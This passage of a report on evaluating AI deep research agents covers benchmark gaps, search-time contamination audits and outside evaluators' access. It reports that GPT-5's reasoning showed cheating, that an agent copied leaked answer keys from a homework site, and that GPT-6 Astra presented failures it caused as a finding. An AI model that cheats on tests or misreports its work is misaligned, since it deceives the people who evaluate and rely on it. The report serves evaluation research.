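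The open agent that combined LangChain's harness with DeepSeek V4 Flash and live web search scored 57.1% on its 24 requests, close to the 58.7% scored by Claude Opus 5, the best proprietary agent in the study. Grok 4.5 scored 56.8% and o3 Deep Research scored 52.2%.

### Testing those results

The clearest problem is that the local harness searches Wikipedia, the source of the criteria. An agent on the open web has to find the same facts among many other sources and may fill its report with true and relevant material that earns no credit. This could explain part of why Qwen3.8 Max scored 11 points higher in the local harness than with its own web search.

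But the two set-ups also organise the work differently. The local harness makes every model split the request into three separate parts, and Qwen's advantage was much larger in breadth (15.5 points) than in depth (6.3). The result with LangChain's harness also shows that an agent can score well without being confined to Wikipedia. Measuring the effect of the source would require running the local harness on a different collection of documents.

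The local harness allows at most 12 searches per request, while LangChain's harness averaged 134 across the 24 requests. LangChain's also averaged 693 model calls per request, compared with 28 in the local harness. DeepSeek V4 Flash's score of 57.1% in LangChain's harness therefore shows what an open-weight model can do with far more searches and model calls. At one cent per search, those searches would cost $1.34 per report, making this agent much less economical than the same model in the local harness.

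LangChain's reports, at 7,130 words, were also about five times as long as the local harness's, so they had more room to meet criteria. Length can't fully explain the difference, since Perplexity's reports averaged nearly 9,000 words and scored lower than Grok's, which averaged about 1,700. But some models in the local harness left much of what they had retrieved out of their reports. In a separate analysis, GLM 5.2 had retrieved enough material for a breadth of 55.0% and a depth of 57.8%, close to the scores of Claude Opus 5's finished reports on the full benchmark. Its own reports scored only 45.7% and 46.4%. Across the seven models, the reports left out 47% of the criteria that the retrieved material had fully met. Better writing could therefore close much of the gap without better search.

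Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the criteria, which may have helped Claude Opus 5. Huang and colleagues checked this by having Kimi K2.6, a model from another company, rebuild ten of the cases. Claude Opus 5 still came first, but its lead fell from 5.6 to 2.6 points over Grok 4.5 and from 10.2 to 6.0 points over GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten cases are too few to measure the bias precisely, but the gap between Claude Opus 5 and the open models may be narrower than in the main table.

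The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is also proprietary, but the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro is a plausible replacement. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the human labels, Gemini scored 0.893 and DeepSeek scored 0.865. Huang and colleagues did not regrade the whole benchmark with DeepSeek, so how switching judges would affect the ranking is unknown.

The 15 other agents were scored on both the 24 requests and the full set of 144, which shows roughly how unreliable results from 24 requests are. Their gaps to o3 Deep Research differed between the two sets by about 2 points on average and 3.3 at most. LangChain led o3 by 5 points on the 24 requests, so it would probably still have led on the full set. The 1.6-point gap to Claude is too small to show which agent is better. Both conclusions rest on one report per request.

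This would also be the hardest open result to reproduce exactly, because the agent searched the live web. Since 10 September 2026, DeepSeek has sent API requests for V4 Flash to a newer model, V4.1 Flash, according to *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026). A team that wants the original has to run the published weights.

### Agreement and disagreement elsewhere

Huang and colleagues list results from earlier benchmarks, some of which contradict the strong results for LangChain's harness. In LiveResearchBench, an open harness called Open DR scored 65.3 for coverage with GPT-5, while o3 Deep Research scored 85.0. GPT-5 with ordinary search tools scored 83.4, so the open harness seems to have lowered GPT-5's score. In Wiki Live Challenge, LangChain's harness with GPT-5 beat o3 Deep Research on breadth, 59.9 to 45.8, but lost on coverage of Wikipedia's facts, 21.0 to 25.1. Both tests paired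 open code with a proprietary model, so they provide evidence about harnesses but not about open-weight models.

Open and closed models scored almost the same on two other benchmarks from 2026 that ran them in the same research workflow. In HiEviDR, Gemma 4 31B scored 19.0 on reports based on Wikipedia and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 19.3. In *From Simple QA to Deep Research*, GPT-5.6 Terra led DeepSeek V4 Pro on one of three measures and trailed slightly on the other two. The models may be equally good at writing reports, or the grading may be unable to detect the difference. The second explanation seems more likely for Gemma, which came last of the 16 agents in DRBench Pro.

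The gap also depends on the task in comparisons that use live search, though these are less controlled. *SAGE* (2026) found that DR Tulu beat agents based on Gemini 2.5 on short questions, while GPT-5 did best overall. Pang and colleagues' agent scored 61.6% on BrowseComp, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro (59.2%) and behind Claude Opus 4.5 (67.8%).

Across the nine finance topics in *FinanceHarness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 with search averaged 33.0 and Tongyi's open-weight agent averaged 28.0. Claude's advantage was largest on policy questions (38.7 to 29.2) and very small on questions about how institutional investors move their money (22.7 to 20.9). On that last topic, the open-source GPT-Researcher scored 28.6, ahead of all four proprietary models.

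In these comparisons, the gap between open and proprietary agents is largest when an agent has to find one obscure fact in a huge collection. For reports on broad topics, the best open agents are close to some proprietary ones, though graders may make them look closer than they are by missing differences in quality.

### The product that goes untested

The frozen-corpus tests are all limited because they do not test the product people use. Chen and colleagues and the Qualcomm team called proprietary models through an API and connected them to a search tool of their own. ChatGPT's deep research adds OpenAI's harness, search engine and instructions, any of which could change the result. Ning and colleagues left the frozen-corpus columns blank for their two commercial systems, from OpenAI and Perplexity, and reported scores only with the companies' own search. *O-Researcher* (2026) uses DeepResearchGym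 as a benchmark and includes four proprietary deep research agents in its comparisons, but using the same questions and grading rules does not freeze what those agents search.

DRBench Pro tested three complete products, but only on the live web, so its results cannot separate the quality of o3's research from the quality of its search engine. Researchers can currently run controlled tests of models, but not of complete products.

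Stored pages also exclude recent information, so an agent searching ClueWeb22 cannot answer a question about a drug approved in 2025. Checking recent news is one of the main reasons to use a web agent. Every question in the *CORE* study has a single reference answer, so the study did not test open-ended reports. Neither *CORE* nor DRBench Pro includes GPT-6 Astra, so the gap between open agents and the strongest proprietary models could be wider than either study found.

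Whether an open agent is an acceptable substitute for a proprietary one therefore depends on the research question. It is a poor substitute for measuring how often ChatGPT's reports contain errors, because that error rate is specific to the product, but it works much better for studying a mechanism that many agents share. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), which examined how agents' scores rise when they find benchmark material online, ran its main experiments on Tongyi DeepResearch. That agent was cheap, and its traces showed every query, page and reasoning step, while Gemini Deep Research revealed only the addresses it had visited and summaries of what it found there. The study then tested several other agents, including Gemini's, to see whether the findings generalized. This approach limits the number of expensive runs, but for the proprietary agents it can confirm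 only externally visible effects.

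## What outside evaluators can and cannot check

Anyone who tests a proprietary agent can count its false citations by reading its report and opening the pages it cites. But they need a trace of the agent's steps to tell whether it worked out an answer or copied it. Outsiders usually cannot repeat tests that a company reports from its own laboratories.

### Who tests, and what they see

An agent's owner can see everything about it and decides which results to publish. The owner may also know better than outsiders how to test it. OpenAI reported that two API settings raised GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games. One kept the model's earlier reasoning and the other compressed long runs. An outside team that left both settings off would have underrated the model.

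Some outside organisations get more access than the public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025 and used another AI system to review the model's reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). METR left some longer extracts from that reasoning out of its public report. Sato, one of its staff, wrote that no redaction affected the conclusions, but readers cannot check this.

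| Evaluator | Traces | Unreleased models and internal data | Owner's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | Full | Yes | Complete |
| Outside evaluator with a special agreement | As agreed | As agreed | Can usually redact, and sometimes delay |
| University or nonprofit testing a proprietary agent | Partial or none | No | None beyond the terms of service |
| University or nonprofit testing an open agent | Full | Not needed | None |

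### An audit that needed traces

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* shows how much more evaluators can check with a full trace. Benchmark questions and answers often end up online, so an agent with web search can find the answer key. Researchers at Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba measured how often agents did this on six medical benchmarks with 6,803 questions. They ran the main tests on Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch.

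They looked for three kinds of leak:

- The search results include the address of a site that hosts benchmarks or exam questions. The team found these by matching addresses against a list of patterns.
- The agent opens a page that contains the wording of the question but not the answer. The team measured the longest stretch of text that the page and the question had in common.
- The agent opens a page that gives both the question and its answer. An LLM judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, decided whether a page did so.

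People then checked the judge's work. About 95% of the answer leaks it reported on one benchmark were real. On part of another benchmark, every leak it reported was real, but it missed about one in six of the actual leaks.

The table gives the share of questions for which the agent opened a page containing the answer, and the agent's scores with and without web search.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer leaked | Score without search | Score with search |
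|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

The traces let the researchers see what happened after a leak. On MedMCQA, the agent had the right answer 19% of the time just before it opened a page with the answer, and 79% of the time one step later. In one run, it found the answer on Chegg, a homework site, and dropped its own reasoning. Pages with only the question had no consistent effect. The presence of an address from the suspicious list was a poor sign of cheating, since on two of the six benchmarks the agent did worse on questions where such an address appeared.

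The study concludes that leaks can inflate a score by up to 4%, which is probably too high for the benchmark it used, Humanity's Last Exam. The figure matches the gap between the agent's overall score (24.8%) and its score on questions for which no suspicious address appeared (20.8%). But the agent opened a page with the answer for only three of the 149 questions. Those pages added at most about two points, even if the agent would have got all three questions wrong without them. The comparison also assumes that questions with and without suspicious addresses are equally hard, so the other two points could reflect easier questions in the first group.

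MedMCQA has enough leaked answers for a better estimate of how much leaks raise the score. Dropping the questions with leaked answers lowers the agent's score from 87% to about 85%. On MedXpertQA, search raised the score by 12 points although fewer than 1% of the answers leaked, so most of that gain probably did not come from leaked answers.

Some of the researchers work for the laboratory that makes Tongyi DeepResearch, so the evaluation is not fully independent. However, they reported a fault in their employer's product and published their results, including the agent's outputs.

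### What the audit could not see in Gemini

The team also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research on 100 MedQA questions. For 60 of them, the agent visited a page containing both the question and the answer. Step Deep Research, a Chinese commercial agent, did so for nine.

Gemini scored 99% with search and 97% without it, so the leaks can have added at most three points on this sample, and a difference of two questions could easily be chance. Gemini does too well on MedQA without search for the benchmark to show whether the agent benefits from leaked answers.

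A harder benchmark would help, but the researchers would still have only a list of the web addresses Gemini visited and summaries of what it found. They could not see its search queries, so they could not tell whether it had looked for the answer key or come across it while researching the disease. They also could not see whether its answer changed after it opened the page, and such a change was the strongest evidence against Tongyi's agent.

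Valyu, another commercial agent, had no leaks on MedQA, apparently because it searches selected sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. When the team switched to PubMedQA, a benchmark made from those papers, most of the answers leaked (78% according to the main text, but 65 of 100 according to the appendix). An agent can therefore show no leaks on a benchmark simply because its search engine does not cover the benchmark's source.

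Cost also limited the tests of commercial agents, which covered 200 questions in total. Testing Gemini alone cost $200, while running Tongyi's agent on all 6,803 questions cost $384.

### A result outsiders cannot rerun

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that in October the company's agents had completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. These are coding agents that help build AI models, not web research agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

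To rerun this test, an outsider would need the tasks, OpenAI's internal code, the same agents and the rules for judging success. Even with these, they would still have to work out why the success rate doubled, because staff choose which tasks to hand over. If staff have learned which tasks suit an agent, the rate will rise even if the agent has not improved. If they now trust agents with harder work, the rate understates the improvement. Giving the same tasks to the March and October agents would separate improvement in the agents from changes in the choice of tasks.

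OpenAI has good reasons not to publish the tasks, because they would reveal what its researchers are working on and how its systems are built. It also published the 75% failure rate, which it could have omitted if it only wanted to impress investors. The 46% is therefore reasonable evidence that OpenAI's agents are useful to its own staff, but other researchers cannot compare their own measurements with it.

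Even with the same models, few academics could afford to recreate the conditions. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users reached $23,000. The highest annual spending Williams and colleagues found among software engineering academics was $50,000, which would cover about three weeks of use by OpenAI's median researcher.

Anthropic supported a judgement about risk partly with a survey of its staff's use of AI models. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, concluded in May that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the small sample, the wording of the questions and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence that was not public. METR did not examine whether Anthropic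 was right to withhold it.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) describes a test that outsiders can copy. One researcher gave three of his own tasks to agents that anyone could buy, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each task. The agents failed all three. Claude Code built a working website for an economic model, but the site's predictions differed widely from the original's. ChatGPT's agent copied an article into a publishing system but invented the footnotes.

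Epoch AI then expanded the test to six models and 11 tasks, including graphic design and short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the work against the criteria it would apply to an employee. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

A model that meets 65% of the criteria has still failed the task, because a person has to find and fix the remaining faults. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, and a reader who saw only the final write-up could easily have believed it.

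*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. A buyer who relied on benchmarks would have missed this difference, because the two models are nearly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

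No model passed any of the tasks, partly because of how Epoch AI chooses them. It had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If it drops every task that a model can do, no model will ever pass one. The average scores are more informative, but they come from a handful of tasks at one employer, graded by people with their own tastes in charts and prose.

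OpenAI's 46% and Epoch AI's zero can both be correct. The tasks differ, and Epoch AI counts a task as complete only if the work meets every criterion, while OpenAI may count any result its staff can use. Epoch AI's evidence is more useful to academics because they can apply its method to public models and to their own work, though they cannot repeat its exact tasks without its files and graders.

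### Employee-like access and its limits

In October 2026, Anthropic began to give a team of outsiders from METR much deeper access, roughly that of an employee, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls within them.

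Anthropic's earlier terms were stricter. Before the October announcement, METR had agreed to do the review reported in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have redacted or blocked the whole review. It did neither, though METR made minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments.

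The first results under the new terms appeared on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. An evaluator without access to internal data would have found it hard to support that disagreement with Anthropic.

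METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, shows the limits of the arrangement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing but cannot check whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions. METR wrote that much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so another team might have read it differently.

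OpenAI made similar agreements in mid-November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. A delay can matter a great deal because the model under test may be on sale for only about a year.

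SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, lacks independence and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

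The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and METR has since published a disagreement with the company. This is some evidence of independence, but it does not answer the point about authority, because METR's access still depends on Anthropic's consent.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors normally check a company's claims against accepted standards, but researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence so that more people can work out what the standards should be. Research agents raise a milder version of this problem because researchers disagree about how to grade a long report. If a private audit gave an agent 80%, the score would mean little without the questions and the grading rules.

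### Whether the deals help other academics

The deals give other academics very little direct help. They cover a few chosen organisations and mainly concern severe risks, such as a model acting against its instructions. They were not set up to measure how often deep research reports contain false citations. A university team also cannot ask METR for the traces behind a published score.

The indirect benefits are more promising. Embedded evaluators can correct a company's exaggerated claims and learn which internal records are worth demanding from other companies. They could also rerun an outside team's experiment on a retired model without the weights leaving the company, which would address the worry about leaks, but neither company has announced such a service.

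Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, argues that evaluators need more than access. According to EconoTimes, she said that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare and that reproducing a test may require the model's weights. An evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the harness, and testing a complete agent is expensive. By 15 December 2026, Anthropic aims to propose ways for governments to fund outside evaluators and protect their access and independence.

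### Free access for evaluators

The European Union already has narrow rules on free access. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) promise adequate free access for an adequate number of independent external evaluators. This covers the most capable version of a model on the market, including its chain of thought (the text it generates while reasoning) where available, and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. Companies must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

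The promise applies only to models powerful enough to pose what EU law calls systemic risk, and its purpose is to help companies monitor that risk. A team would therefore have a good case for access if it were studying whether an agent could help someone make a biological weapon, but probably not if it were studying whether the agent misquotes history journals. The Code covers models rather than complete products, so it doesn't guarantee access to the search engine and harness behind a deep research report. It also doesn't require companies to keep an old version in service so that a second team can repeat a study.

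Free access for all academics would be expensive, and companies would have to decide who counts as an academic. Cost is a weaker objection to a fixed allowance for small studies. Huang and colleagues paid $2.13 a report for OpenAI's agent. At that price, an allowance of 300 reports would cover 60 questions with five runs each and cost the company at most $639, since list prices include its profit. To provide proper records, the allowance would have to be for API use rather than for ChatGPT accounts like the free ones OpenAI offers scientists.

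An independent body could choose which researchers get access, so that a company could not use access to reward friendly ones. Misuse is a stronger reason for caution when evaluators want a model without its safeguards, and hardly a reason when they want an agent that the company already sells to the public.

### Terms of service and legal protection

A company's terms can restrict research even when they don't mention benchmarks. OpenAI's terms for individual users that took effect in December 2024 prohibited automated extraction of output and attempts to get around usage limits. These rules allowed a team to test ChatGPT's deep research and publish the results, but not to write a program to enter the questions on the website, which helps explain why studies without API access rely on people to type them in.

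The same terms also prohibited using ChatGPT's output to develop models that compete with OpenAI. That could matter to people who build open agents, because the cheapest way to train one is often to imitate a stronger model. It is unclear whether a free academic agent competes with OpenAI, so a cautious university lawyer might advise against training one on ChatGPT's output.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts for testing. They argued that company-run access programmes are no substitute because they admit too few people and depend on the company's goodwill. The EU Code includes a version of this protection. Signatories agree not to retaliate against the external evaluators it covers for testing a model or publishing findings, and normally cannot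 delay publication by more than 30 business days.

An attacker could pose as a researcher, so the Code sets conditions for evaluators. For example, they must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data or use their findings to make threats. A company can still suspend anyone who breaks these conditions, though it may struggle to tell a researcher from an attacker until after the test.

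Legal protection would most help studies that try to make an agent misbehave or reveal its hidden instructions. It would do little for a team that only wants to count correct answers, because such a team already faces little legal risk.

### Traces and older versions

The contamination study asks companies to provide an agent's search queries, the web addresses it retrieved and the evidence it used along the way. Companies have a commercial reason to refuse, because competitors can train their own agents on traces this detailed. About two thirds of DR Tulu's improvement came from training a small model to imitate GPT-5. Traces may also contain copyrighted text from the pages an agent has read.

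A log of queries, addresses and times avoids most of these problems. It leaves out the model's reasoning and the text of the pages, so it is much less useful for training but still shows whether an agent searched for a benchmark by name. OpenAI's API for o3 Deep Research already returned queries and opened pages, which suggests that the company did not consider them highly sensitive. The log would not show why the agent changed its answer, but an embedded evaluator could look for the reason in the full trace.

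Keeping old versions available is more expensive than providing a log. If companies reopened retired models only on scheduled days, even one reopening after publication would help, since many readers first learn of an experiment from the paper. This would help more with tests on a frozen corpus than with live research, because the web would still have changed since the original experiment.

### What journals and conferences could require

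Journals could set reporting rules for studies of proprietary agents without any company's permission. They could require the exact model version or, if the company does not reveal it, the product name and the dates of the runs. They could also require the subscription plan, the settings, the number of runs, the total cost and copies of all the reports. Researchers can easily record these details during a study but often cannot recover them afterwards. Dong et al. and Williams et al. found that papers rarely give the exact version or the cost.

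NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, already has authors complete a checklist covering the computing resources behind each experiment and whether the whole project, including failed experiments, used more than those reported. Under the checklist's guidelines, access to closed models may be limited, but other researchers should have some way to reproduce or verify the results. The questions about computing resources focus on processors, so an author could answer them fully without mentioning a $3,000 API bill.

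Requiring full records is a better compromise than rejecting every paper whose experiments others cannot rerun. Rejection would remove a lot of weak evidence, but it would also stop academics from publishing tests of the products that most people use. With full records, readers can check the grading even after the agent is no longer available. Editors would have to check that authors comply, since even ACM's "reusable" badge did not guarantee that an artifact would run.

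Rules on openness can conflict with the need to keep benchmark answers off the web. The contamination study recommends private test sets, controlled access and a ban on redistributing questions. But a benchmark is hard to trust if outsiders cannot inspect it. When Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four. A possible compromise is to let registered researchers see the questions if they agree not to post them, and to publish each set once a new one replaces it.
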